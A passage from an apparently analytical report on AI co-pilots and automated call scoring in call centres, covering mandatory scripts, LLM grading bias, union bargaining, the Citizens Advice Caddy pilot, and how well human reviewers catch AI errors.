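These are correlations, and Doellgast and O'Brady did not separate the effect of scripts from other conditions. Workers under high stress also reported more abuse from customers, more discipline and more fear of losing their jobs. A stressed worker may find the same script more restrictive than a relaxed colleague does. Union representatives emailed the survey in December 2017, and only about 5 per cent of the workers the union represented at the companies surveyed replied. The most frustrated workers may have been the most likely to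 reply.

The survey report also cites an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. Wegge and colleagues simulated call-centre work in 2007 and found that people had higher levels of a salivary protein that indicates strain when they had to serve customers quickly while keeping to a script. The BT worker described a similar conflict.

Results from one company in the survey suggest that control over wording is not enough to reduce stress. Fewer than 8 per cent of its workers had to follow a script word for word, and a third had no script at all, yet they were about as stressed as workers at most of the other companies. They had little say over decisions such as prices and credits. This may not explain their stress, since only about 80 people from the company took part and they also reported the most problems with technology. Still, choosing how to word a refusal is little comfort to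 workers who think the customer should get a refund.

Doellgast and O'Brady measured how workers felt, not whether they caught mistakes. A worker could be relaxed because she had stopped worrying about whether her answers were right. The survey is therefore a good reason to give workers more control for their own sake, but only indirect evidence that more control would help them oversee a co-pilot better.

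### Why employers make prompts mandatory

Some words should be the same on every call. Bahala's script begins by telling the customer that the company may record the call, and in some places a worker who skipped this line could cause her employer to break the law. A lender may need its workers to use approved wording when they explain an interest rate or a right to cancel. Customers are unlikely to say anything that makes these words wrong, so workers lose little useful discretion by reading them out.

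Employers can also defend compulsory answers as fairer. If one worker grants a refund after 33 days out of sympathy and the next refuses, the outcome depends on who picks up the phone. But a binding rule also makes mistakes consistent. If the co-pilot counts 30 days from the order date and every worker has to comply, every customer whose parcel came late may get the wrong answer. The company also loses the overrides that could have alerted it to the fault.

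The case for mandatory prompts is strongest for novices. A worker in her second week may not know which of her doubts are sensible, and customers will get better answers if she follows the co-pilot's good suggestions than if she replaces them with bad guesses. A compulsory prompt also protects her from blame if the answer is wrong. At Alibaba, however, the lowest-rated workers gained most from a co-pilot they were free to ignore. That result supports giving novices good advice, but it doesn't show whether forcing them to take it would help further.

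Experienced workers have less to gain from being required to follow AI suggestions, and the calls that reach them may be getting less suitable for such a requirement. Sean O'Brady, one of the two researchers behind the US survey, told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that AI now handles simple requests and leaves workers with the complicated ones that make customers angry. Mandatory prompts suit calls that are much alike, which are also the calls companies find easiest to hand over to a chatbot.

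Employers can require exact wording for legal notices, treat suggested diagnoses and remedies as advice, and relax the rules as workers gain experience. They can also let a worker who doubts a compulsory answer pass the call, without penalty, to someone with the authority to change it. O'Brady said that some union agreements already restrict managers' use of performance data to discipline workers, which would reduce the risk of a penalty.

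A company may reasonably require its call workers to follow the co-pilot's answers. But it then can't also describe those workers as overseeing the answers, and must give that job to someone who can change the answers.

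## Automated call scores and workers' power to challenge them

An employer can also control what workers say by having software grade every call, without giving an order. The human in the loop is then the manager who reviews the score.

### From a few calls to every call

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that people traditionally review less than 5 per cent of a call centre's conversations. The researchers did the work at Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres. They describe how a language model takes over the reviewing. The model reads the transcript of a recorded call and answers yes-or-no questions from a scorecard, such as whether the worker greeted the customer or acknowledged their concern. It also writes coaching notes on what the worker did well and should improve.

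The company usually gives each question a weight and adds up the points. A manager can use the total to coach workers, set bonuses or support disciplinary action. Some products also estimate the mood of the conversation, which vendors call sentiment analysis.

The scorecard determines what counts as a good call. In the refund example, the worker found the courier's record, correctly granted the refund and scored 62. This invented scorecard would produce that result:

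| Question | Correct refund | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Did she check the customer's identity? (22 points) | 22 | 22 |
| Did she acknowledge his concern? (20) | 20 | 20 |
| Did she explain the decision clearly? (20) | 20 | 20 |
| Did she offer a voucher? (20) | 0 | 20 |
| Did she finish within six minutes? (18) | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 62 | 100 |

Every question is reasonable, and the software answered each one correctly, but none covers whether the customer got what the retailer owed him. A worker who wrongly turned him away would therefore have scored 38 points more. No one could tell from the transcript alone whether the customer got what he was owed, because the true delivery date is in the courier's record. A manager who checked only that the answers matched the recording would confirm both scores.

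Software that grades every call removes the sampling error that arises when a supervisor grades only a few. Suppose a worker takes 1,200 calls a month, and her scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a supervisor averages five of those calls, the result will typically be six or seven points away from the worker's true monthly average (15 divided by the square root of 5), so luck could decide whether she gets a bonus.

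Averaging scores over many calls does not remove an error that affects every call. If the software misrecognises a worker's speech because of her accent and takes four points off each call, her average over 1,200 calls will be four points too low. Her manager may also trust that average more than the average of a supervisor's scores, because it is based on so many calls.

### A script that nobody ordered

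Suppose the retailer has no script and tells workers to offer vouchers when they think it makes sense. The scorecard still gives 20 points for the offer. A worker who gets a score after every call soon learns that calls without the offer score lower, and she starts to make the offer every time.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the company does with the scores. Suppose £80 of her monthly bonus depends on her average score, at £4 a point. If she leaves out the voucher offer on one of her 1,200 calls that month, that call loses 20 points and she loses about 7p. Leaving it out of a quarter of her calls costs her £20. She can afford to use her judgment in an unusual case, but not routinely. If the company instead calls her to a meeting whenever a call scores below 70, the refund call alone would be enough to trigger one.

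Workers who use a co-pilot can face the same pressure. If a scorecard includes the question "Did she offer the recommended solution?", workers lose points for every override, including the correct ones, even if company policy lets them ignore suggestions. Some Kaiser nurses described getting lower scores for overrides.

Workers who know the scoring criteria can try to meet them even when this means helping the customer less. A Teleperformance worker in Greece told Dencik and colleagues that the job was in some way not about helping the caller, and that "you are meant to please the system". Workers who don't know the criteria still have a reason to be cautious. They may repeat whatever they said on a call that scored well, and avoid jokes, long explanations and unusual remedies.

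Companies therefore face a dilemma over whether to publish the scoring criteria. Workers need the criteria to contest a score, but publishing them also gives workers a more exact script to follow. Publishing is still the better choice, because workers who can see a bad question can object to it.

### Same call, different name

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether details that should make no difference can change a score. They took 3,000 real transcripts and altered one detail at a time. They changed the worker's name from John to Sathya, for example, or added that the worker used a screen reader, or made polite phrases more polite. Another language model checked that each altered transcript kept its original meaning. The researchers then had 18 language models grade both versions, and calculated what they call the counterfactual flip rate:

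flip rate = pairs of yes-or-no answers that differ ÷ all pairs compared

The rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changed, so 54 changes in 1,000 pairs would give a rate of 5.4 per cent. The reported rates ranged from 5.4 to 13.0 per cent. On a scorecard with 50 questions, that would mean about three to seven changed answers. The rate counts switches in both directions, so some changes might cancel out, and it doesn't show which workers gain and which lose.

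The rate rose as high as 16.4 per cent when the models also received information about the worker's past performance. Human supervisors may be just as prone to listen for faults in someone with a bad record. But if one undeserved low score makes the next more likely, a manager may mistake the series of low scores for a steady decline in the worker's performance. Companies can reduce this risk by withholding the worker's history from the model.

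Larger models were generally fairer, so newer ones may do better. The fairest models were not necessarily the most accurate, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

A worker has almost no chance of catching this kind of error herself, because she would need to know how the software would have graded the same call under another name. Her manager wouldn't find out by listening to the recording either. The company or the vendor has to run the comparison across many calls, so a right to appeal individual scores can't replace regular testing of the software.

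### When a manager can correct the score

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how British workers experience call scoring. It draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. Among the call workers surveyed in telecommunications and finance, 81.3 per cent had their voices constantly recorded. Pannini and Benassi say that this recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but the percentage measures only recording, so the share whose calls are scored may be lower.

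Union representatives said that measures related to sentiment could affect variable pay, the part that depends on performance, by up to 40 per cent. For a worker with a basic wage of £2,000 a month and up to £200 in variable pay, the most at stake would be £80, or just under 4 per cent of her total pay. That is still a strong reason to care about a score that nobody can explain.

Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. Software developers and managers usually assured workers that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many union representatives doubted this, and feared that it also analysed tone and penalised workers for their accents or for being neurodivergent.

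Both sides could be partly right. Scoring software that uses only a transcript can't detect an accent, but the speech recognition that produces the transcript can garble accented speech. If a worker reads out a required legal notice and the transcript garbles it, the scoring software may mark the notice as missing.

When sentiment analysis scores a call wrongly, a manager who listens to the recording can easily correct the score. In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, while in others they found it hard to get a review. Workers seemed less negative about sentiment analysis where they could more easily challenge a score and have a manager correct it.

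This finding comes from interviews and concerns workers' feelings. The call centres with good appeals may also have had kinder managers or stronger unions, which could explain those feelings. The research also doesn't establish that reviews made the scores more accurate, because a worker may feel better after a sympathetic hearing even if her score doesn't change.

Pannini and Benassi also found that many managers understood little about the algorithms behind the evaluations. How much this matters depends on what the manager is reviewing. Anyone can listen to a recording and tell whether the worker greeted the customer. But if the software rates the mood of the call at 40 out of 100, a manager who doesn't know how it reached that figure can only replace it with her own impression. Under the six tests for oversight, she has authority and some evidence but may lack the skill to judge the score.

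A manager may also lack the time to review the scores. Suppose she has 15 workers who each take 1,200 calls a month, and the software gives 5 per cent of the calls a failing score. Listening to all 900 failed calls at six minutes each would take 90 hours, more than half her working month. Appeals help by directing her to the scores that workers think are wrong.

But workers have no reason to appeal against a score that is too high. The manager would never learn of the wrong refusal that earned 100 points unless the customer complained. An appeals process mainly protects workers, so companies need another check, such as reviewing a random sample of high-scoring calls, to protect customers.

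### Co-op Legal Services

In October 2026, *The Guardian* reported a whistleblower's account of call scoring at Co-op Legal Services, a British company that advises customers on wills, probate and estates. The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises the report and gives the company's response. The system comes from OpenAI, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives the call a percentage score. It also sends pass and fail results to managers, who use the data to analyse workers' performance.

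bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), another summary of the *Guardian* report, adds that the company had introduced the system within the previous two months for dozens of staff, and also used it to increase sales. Some of the callers have recently lost a relative. One worker said the monitoring was different from having someone listen occasionally to check that staff were following the rules, because it covered every word.

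The company rejected the criticism. It told Rose that AI lets it review all its conversations with clients, which helps it keep standards high, coach staff and meet its obligations to the solicitors' regulator. It had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and a recent staff survey contained no negative references to it. It also said that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions.

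The company has a good reason to check more calls. A client who gets bad advice about a will may never find out, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to find mistakes. The critics' evidence is limited, since neither Rose nor bdnews24 describes a wrong score or a worker who lost pay because of one.

A lack of formal complaints after two months is weak evidence that staff are content, particularly when the people who criticised the system did so anonymously. Whether the tool is a decision-maker, which has been denied, depends on how managers use its scores. If they listen to a failed call before acting on it, the decision may well be theirs, but if they go straight from the "fail" to a coaching meeting, the software has in effect decided who needs correcting. In its reply to Rose, the company does not say whether workers can see or contest their scores.

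The company also said that it wants to keep empathy central to its service. Software that grades empathy could make the service less empathetic if workers learn which condolences the software recognises and recite them to every bereaved caller. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues included this risk in their tests by comparing "I understand" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" in calls where the worker solved the problem equally well.

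### Searching for mistakes

Transcripts of every call can also help an employer to dismiss someone, as Sean O'Brady, who co-wrote the US survey of call workers, explained in his interview with Isaacs. Employers covered by a union agreement generally need just cause to fire a worker. In the past, if a manager raised one bad call, the union could reply that the worker had lacked training or had a bad week, and that her record over the year was good.

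Managers can now use transcripts produced by language models to find every error made by a worker they want to remove. O'Brady's examples are a worker who complained about working conditions and one who took a lot of leave. Even the best workers make mistakes, so a manager could compile a list of errors for anyone. Arbitrators, who rule on disputes between unions and employers, often don't see from the list that the employer has singled the worker out.

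Dismissing a worker for mistakes found by an automated search of her calls can be unfair even if every mistake is real. A worker who makes a small mistake in 2 per cent of her calls, or 24 a month, makes 288 a year, which can look damning. A supervisor who listened to five calls a month would come across roughly one of them in a year. Even if a manager checked all 288 against the recordings and confirmed them, an arbitrator would need to know how many mistakes the same search finds for her colleagues. If the typical colleague made 400, the company would be dismissing one of its more careful workers.

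O'Brady bases his account on what he has learned from studying unions, and he gives no figures for how often such dismissals happen. He says that unions are still working hard to protect these workers, but that some find it increasingly difficult.

He has also found that workers have become less willing to challenge their employers. Many call workers like working from home but have no legal right to it in Canada, so they avoid conflict with managers who could call them back to the office. Grievances have fallen as a result. An employer who counts grievances to judge whether workers accept its software may therefore be measuring their fear of losing remote work.

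### What bargaining can change

Workers who can't safely challenge a score alone may be able to challenge the scoring system together. *Contested Automation* (2026) analyses how unions contest the harm that algorithms and AI do to job quality in call centres. It combines labour process theory with power resources theory, which explains what workers win by the power they draw from sources such as a strong union, scarce skills or legal rights.

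Its subtitle includes the term "double indeterminacy", which Chris Smith introduced into labour process theory in 2006. The term means that an employment contract leaves open both how long the worker will stay and how much effort she will make. She can leave for a better job, and the employer can replace her or move the work elsewhere.

Call scoring gives employers more control over effort, but it can also drive good workers away. Employers worry about this most when those workers are hard to replace, like the foreign-language speakers in Glasgow. A worker with no rare skill, in a town with few other jobs, can't convincingly threaten to leave, so she has more to gain from having a union bargain for her.

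Unions have bargained for limits at several stages, from recording calls to disciplining workers. The strictest agreements limit what data employers may collect. Many German works agreements, which elected works councils negotiate with management, ban collecting individual performance data, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, by Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser. O'Brady and colleagues examined cases in Germany and Italy where employers could monitor teams but not individual workers.

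Under a team-only rule, a manager could learn that a team of 12 had misstated the returns policy in 6 per cent of its calls, and arrange training for all of them. She couldn't use the software to find out who had made the mistakes, to give one worker a score of 62, or to list another's 288 errors. But a worker who regularly misinforms customers may not get the help she needs. O'Brady says managers often accept such rules because they encourage professionalism and reduce the costs of unhealthy work, but that this works best where unions and legal rights are strong.

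Other agreements restrict what managers do with the data. One that O'Brady mentions forbids using keyword searches to track calls. This would once have prevented managers from searching calls for mistakes. But a language model can find a rude or inaccurate remark without a keyword, so unions may now need broader wording.

At Deutsche Telekom in Germany, works agreements restrict supervisors' access to individual performance data and require the company to use the data to develop workers, not to discipline them. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) has won agreements with US telecommunications companies that protect workers who miss certain time targets and reserve monitoring mainly for training. Doellgast and Geiser say that these agreements still protect workers from unfair discipline now that AI evaluates their tone of voice and whether they keep to a script.

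An article on Portside reports that Deutsche Telekom's workers also won a ban on algorithms firing anyone without human involvement. This is a useful minimum, but a manager might satisfy it by approving a dismissal without looking into the case. A rule against using scores for discipline protects workers better because it doesn't depend on how carefully a manager reviews each case.

Workers also have more influence if they can negotiate before the company buys the software. Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. Deutsche Telekom has to consult its works council before it buys new technology. The company and the council assess the risks to workers and decide together whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate over its use.

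Protecting workers in how calls are scored may have improved oversight of the co-pilot's advice at Deutsche Telekom. A worker who doesn't expect a recorded disagreement to count against her has more reason to report a wrong answer. The company's call workers could choose whether and how to use the co-pilot, which looked up information during calls. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes. Managers reported better service scores and fewer customers who had to ring back.

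However, the case study doesn't isolate the effect of the monitoring rules, because the company's workers also had job security and a say in how it introduced AI. Geiser is the CWA's research director, so she has an interest in showing that bargaining works.

Countries can reach similar protections in different ways. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives at both companies acted to protect privacy and discretion from monitoring and scheduling software, but they drew on different sources of power, including legal rights to share in decisions, enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between unions and management.

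Most American workers have no union contract, and those who do may not know what it contains. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 union members across the economy in early 2025. Of these, 38 per cent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or monitoring, and 42 per cent didn't know. The most common provision, reported by 23 per cent, required the employer to tell workers before introducing such tools. Only 12 per cent reported a right to correct the data, which a worker would need if the software misheard her.

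The survey measured what members believed, so the contracts may contain more protection than members reported. A union representative can use a clause that members have never heard of, but a worker who doesn't know she can dispute a score is unlikely to ask for help. Newer contracts did not seem to be better, since 36 per cent of members with a contract from 2024 or 2025 reported a provision, compared with 51 per cent of those whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier.

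These figures are a poor guide to call centres because the survey classified people by industry, and call workers are spread across several. Finance was one of the industries where members most often reported provisions, but the sample included only 23 finance workers, so each accounts for more than four percentage points of the finance result.

Members whose contracts gave them a right to correct data tended to feel that they understood the monitoring tools and had influence over technology at work. Those with a right to dispute decisions also tended to report better understanding, but no greater influence. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that these are correlations, but they are consistent with the fact that a worker can win back points after one call without changing how the software grades the next.

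### The software or the manager

The workers whom Dencik and colleagues interviewed in Britain and Greece tended to blame managers and their employers' business models more than the software. Much of the argument for regulating call scoring assumes instead that the software needs restraining. A Greek Teleperformance worker, describing how monitoring affected people, said "It's the supervisor", not a computer. A colleague of hers said that some supervisors were friendly and others misused their power.

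A BT worker described a score that needs a manager's judgment. BT measured how closely he kept to his scheduled breaks. If a customer kept him talking a few minutes into his break, his score fell, even though he couldn't end the call. A strict manager could use the drop against him, though a sensible one would ignore it.

Another BT worker knew a senior person in human resources who admitted that managers with a grudge would find something in the system to force a worker out. Dencik and colleagues did their interviews in 2022 and early 2023, before call centres widely used language models to grade calls. The practice O'Brady describes is therefore older than the technology, although language models have made it much easier.

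The interviews don't show that the software is harmless. Dencik and colleagues also discuss Wolfie Christl's 2023 case study of call-centre software for Cracked Labs, an Austrian research institute. Christl described products that schedule workers, allocate calls, measure performance and analyse voices, and compared on-screen displays of waiting calls to a "virtual whip". A manager can ignore such a display, but its designers have decided what she and her workers will see all day. The software makes some kinds of control easy, and managers decide how far to use them, often under pressure from directors or a client's contract.

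Workers may also blame managers partly because they know which supervisor reprimanded them, but not who decided that a warm greeting was worth 20 points. The sample may have reinforced this view, since the researchers found many of the BT workers through union contacts and a large proportion of them belonged to the union. Some of the Greek interviewees did other jobs, such as moderating social media.

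Some workers accepted constant measurement as part of the job. One at BT said the company had always tracked its staff and had no other way to manage so much information. A Teleperformance worker in Greece said nobody there could imagine working without being measured. Others resisted by turning their cameras away or putting something heavy on the keyboard so that they appeared to be working.

If the workers are right about where the problem lies, asking a worker's own manager to review her scores is a weak safeguard. A fair manager can correct the software's mistakes, but the review won't protect her from a manager who wants to get rid of her and has a list of genuine errors from the software. She then needs a reviewer who doesn't answer to the manager and can see her colleagues' results as well as her own. Deutsche Telekom has gone some way towards this with a joint group of management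 and worker representatives that reviews how the company uses employee data.

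## How many errors a human reviewer catches

A reviewer who is independent, skilled and free to change anything can still miss a mistake. In the advice loop, the reviewer is usually the call worker, who has a customer waiting. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that helps people in England and Wales with problems such as benefits, debt and housing, has tried a stricter arrangement in which a more experienced colleague checks the co-pilot's answer before the call worker sees it.

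### Caddy

Citizens Advice staff in Greater Manchester built the co-pilot, Caddy, and developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explained the process in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a question-and-answer page from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* adds details of the supervisor's part. In the pilot, it worked like this:

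1. A client describes a problem to a call worker, whom Citizens Advice calls an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's chat software.
3. Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's own reference library, and drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any edits or comments, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
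5. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client in her own words.

If the supervisor rejected the draft, the adviser would see only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's guide *Introducing Caddy*.

The supervisor does well on most of the six tests for oversight. She has skill and authority, and her rejection stops the answer. Her evidence is weaker because, although the links let her check the rules, she hasn't spoken to the client and relies on the adviser's question for the facts of the case. If the adviser forgets to mention that the client lives with a partner, Caddy may give an answer that would be correct for a single person, and the supervisor may approve it. Stanford Law School lists vague and incomplete questions among the causes of Caddy's poor answers.

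i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. Its summary, *Caddy*, reports that advisers with the co-pilot were twice as likely to feel confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' issues. An answer took about four minutes to come back, including the supervisor's check, and 80 per cent of answers were good enough to pass to advisers unrevised. The summary doesn't give a sample size. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices and reports the same 80 per cent, so the two accounts probably concern the same exercise.

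Reports differ on how much time was saved. Stanford Law School says that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4, while Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) says that the average phone call shortened from 8 minutes to 4. Both could be true if only some calls needed a supervisor's help. Neither figure shows how long supervisors spent reading the drafts.

The trial also can't show how much the supervisors' checks improved the advice. It compared advisers who had Caddy with advisers who didn't, and everyone who had Caddy also had a supervisor checking its answers. The 80 per cent is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Law School treats it as Caddy's accuracy. The two are equal only if the number of wrong answers that supervisors approved equals the number of right answers they didn't approve.

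Citizens Advice may since have relaxed the checks. In March 2025, Pearson called the supervisor's role "a crucial safeguard", but said Citizens Advice planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. Some advisers in the pilot had wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the developers hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that needed no further review. A more recent i.AI page, *Building better frontline services*, says Caddy routes answers for human checks "when needed". This suggests that supervisors no longer check every answer, but i.AI doesn't say who or what decides when a check is needed.

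Over 40 local offices now use Caddy, and i.AI reports a 90 per cent approval rating from advisers. This rating measures how much advisers like the tool, not the share of its answers that were approved.

### The same pass rate, four times the doubt

The number of the AI's errors that survive a review depends on three quantities:

errors left = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of answers, e is the share that are wrong before review, and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. She may also introduce errors into correct answers, and those have to be added.

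Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer who passes 800 unchanged. These invented figures fit two very different reviewers:

| | Catches every error | Catches 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers changed | 100 | 20 |
| Correct answers changed | 100 | 180 |
| Correct answers passed | 800 | 720 |
| Wrong answers passed | 0 | 80 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 20% |

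The second reviewer changed a fifth of the wrong answers and a fifth of the correct ones. She would have caught as many errors by checking a random fifth of the answers. Of the answers she passed, 10 per cent were wrong, the same share as before her review.

The table's figures hold only if changing a correct answer does no harm, as when a reviewer just makes it friendlier. If one in 20 of those changes introduced a mistake, the first reviewer would leave 5 errors and the second would leave 89.

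The errors a reviewer introduces matter more as the AI improves. A hypothetical reviewer might correct half of the AI's errors and spoil 1 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, she removes 50 errors and adds 9, which leaves customers much better off. If it gets only 10 wrong, she removes 5 and adds about 10, which makes the service slightly worse.

### Measuring the detection rate

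A count of overrides has the same weakness as a pass rate, because it may fall when the co-pilot improves or when the reviewer becomes less careful.

Frequent editing can be a misleading sign of careful review, as studies of AI-drafted replies to patients show. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they sent. In an experiment with different doctors, which Biro and colleagues published in April 2025, participants missed on average two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The findings don't conflict, because someone can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that it leaves out a warning.

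A company can measure detection directly by planting errors. It changes some real answers to include mistakes like those the co-pilot actually makes, mixes them into the reviewer's normal work and counts how many she catches. The software must stop any planted error she approves from reaching a customer. The company should also tell staff about the tests and keep the results out of disciplinary files, or reviewers may start rejecting sound answers to be safe. The test can still overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if they make errors so common that reviewers become more alert than usual.

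The alternative is blind re-checking, in which an expert works out the right answer without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. The company then compares all three, using samples of both the answers the reviewer passed and those she changed. In the example above, an expert might re-check 200 of the 800 passed answers and find 10 wrong, which implies about 40 among all 800. The expert might also find that 60 of the 200 changed answers had originally been wrong. The AI would then have made about 100 errors, of which the reviewer caught 60. Checking only the passed answers would have shown how many errors were left, but not the detection rate.

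Blind re-checking uses real mistakes, but it requires a large sample when mistakes are rare. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, re-checking 1,000 will turn up about 10 errors. A reviewer who caught seven of them could have a true detection rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. If she caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 60 to 79 per cent.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's, then shows the differences side by side. A call worker who did this for every suggestion would lose most of the time the co-pilot saves her, but a supervisor could do it for a few answers a day, giving the company a running estimate of how often the supervisor and the co-pilot disagree.

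### Obvious errors and errors of rule

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of errors people catch also varies greatly with the kind of error.

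Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made in earlier work. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

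Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of errors where the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke the rules on what counted as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The co-pilot's mistake in the original refund call, counting the 30 days from the order date, was of the harder kind.

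Participants also rejected correct answers. For one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required some knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy. Only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. If their decisions had gone into a database, the review would usually have replaced or removed a correct figure.

Beck and colleagues made half of the participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This small extra step led them to reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68 per cent with the step and 66 per cent without it). Requiring call workers to justify each override could have both effects, and a company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss them.

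A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. A larger bonus might have more effect in a call centre, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better overall because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct answers.

People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, but those who spent longer on the whole task tended to catch more errors.

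### Deference or lack of knowledge

A low detection rate doesn't prove automation bias, because someone who misunderstands the rule may agree with the AI without deferring to it. Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw an AI figure, so the results can't show how many people would have picked the same wrong number without it.

NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive suggestions without errors and others to receive suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because the assignment was random, the bad advice must have lowered their scores.

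Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

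Other researchers think experiments like these exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real job.

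That is a fair objection to applying Beck and colleagues' percentages directly to Citizens Advice, whose supervisors know the subject and care what happens to the client. It applies less to the doctors who miss two-thirds of faulty drafts, since answering patients is part of their job. Many call workers are also more like the online workers than the experts, because they are new and lose money or marks if they are slow.

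Most of these experiments used written material that people could study without interruption. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested conditions closer to those of an assisted call, because doctors heard suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. It too found signs of overreliance.

### Good results with little checking

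People can do better work with an AI while overseeing it poorly. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons.

Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejecting an idea. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. One of these groups also received written reasons for the recommendations, which led people to follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. They also found some evidence that the reasons made people reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

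If a call worker alone gives the right answer in 70 cases out of 100 and her co-pilot is right in 90, she can raise her score by 20 points by approving everything it suggests. She would catch none of its 10 errors. The better results at Citizens Advice are therefore good evidence for using Caddy with a supervisor, but they aren't evidence that the supervisors caught its mistakes.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports a case where human review itself helped. Researchers had AI carry out 280 runs of social science research under different arrangements. In one arrangement, the project leader could refuse to approve the result. Three experts graded the output without knowing which arrangement had produced it. The study concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable.

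The study counted a run as a success if the project leader refused to publish because of a design flaw. That makes sense in research, where nobody has to publish a bad paper. But a call worker who rejects the co-pilot's answer still has to help the customer. The experts also didn't always agree. Their average agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so even a careful re-check gives only an estimate of how many errors the reviewer missed.

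### Supervising an AI agent

When an AI agent talks to the customer directly, the worker supervising it has to notice problems in a conversation she isn't part of. Wang and colleagues note that there is little field evidence on this. The most relevant study is their experiment at Alibaba, in which call workers supervised an AI agent's chats alongside their own.

Workers repaired the AI agent's failures well when monitoring software detected them early enough. In 4,879 chats, the software detected a request that the AI couldn't handle and called in a worker. These chats took about a fifth longer than similar ones that people had handled from the start, but customers rated them just as highly and were no more likely to return with the same problem.

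Workers started only 19 per cent of the takeovers. That figure doesn't measure how many errors they detect, because the software may often have acted before they could. The study also doesn't establish how many errors went unnoticed in the chats that the AI agent finished alone. Customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by humans, but came back no more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication. That is plausible, but customers who believed a wrong answer wouldn't come back either.

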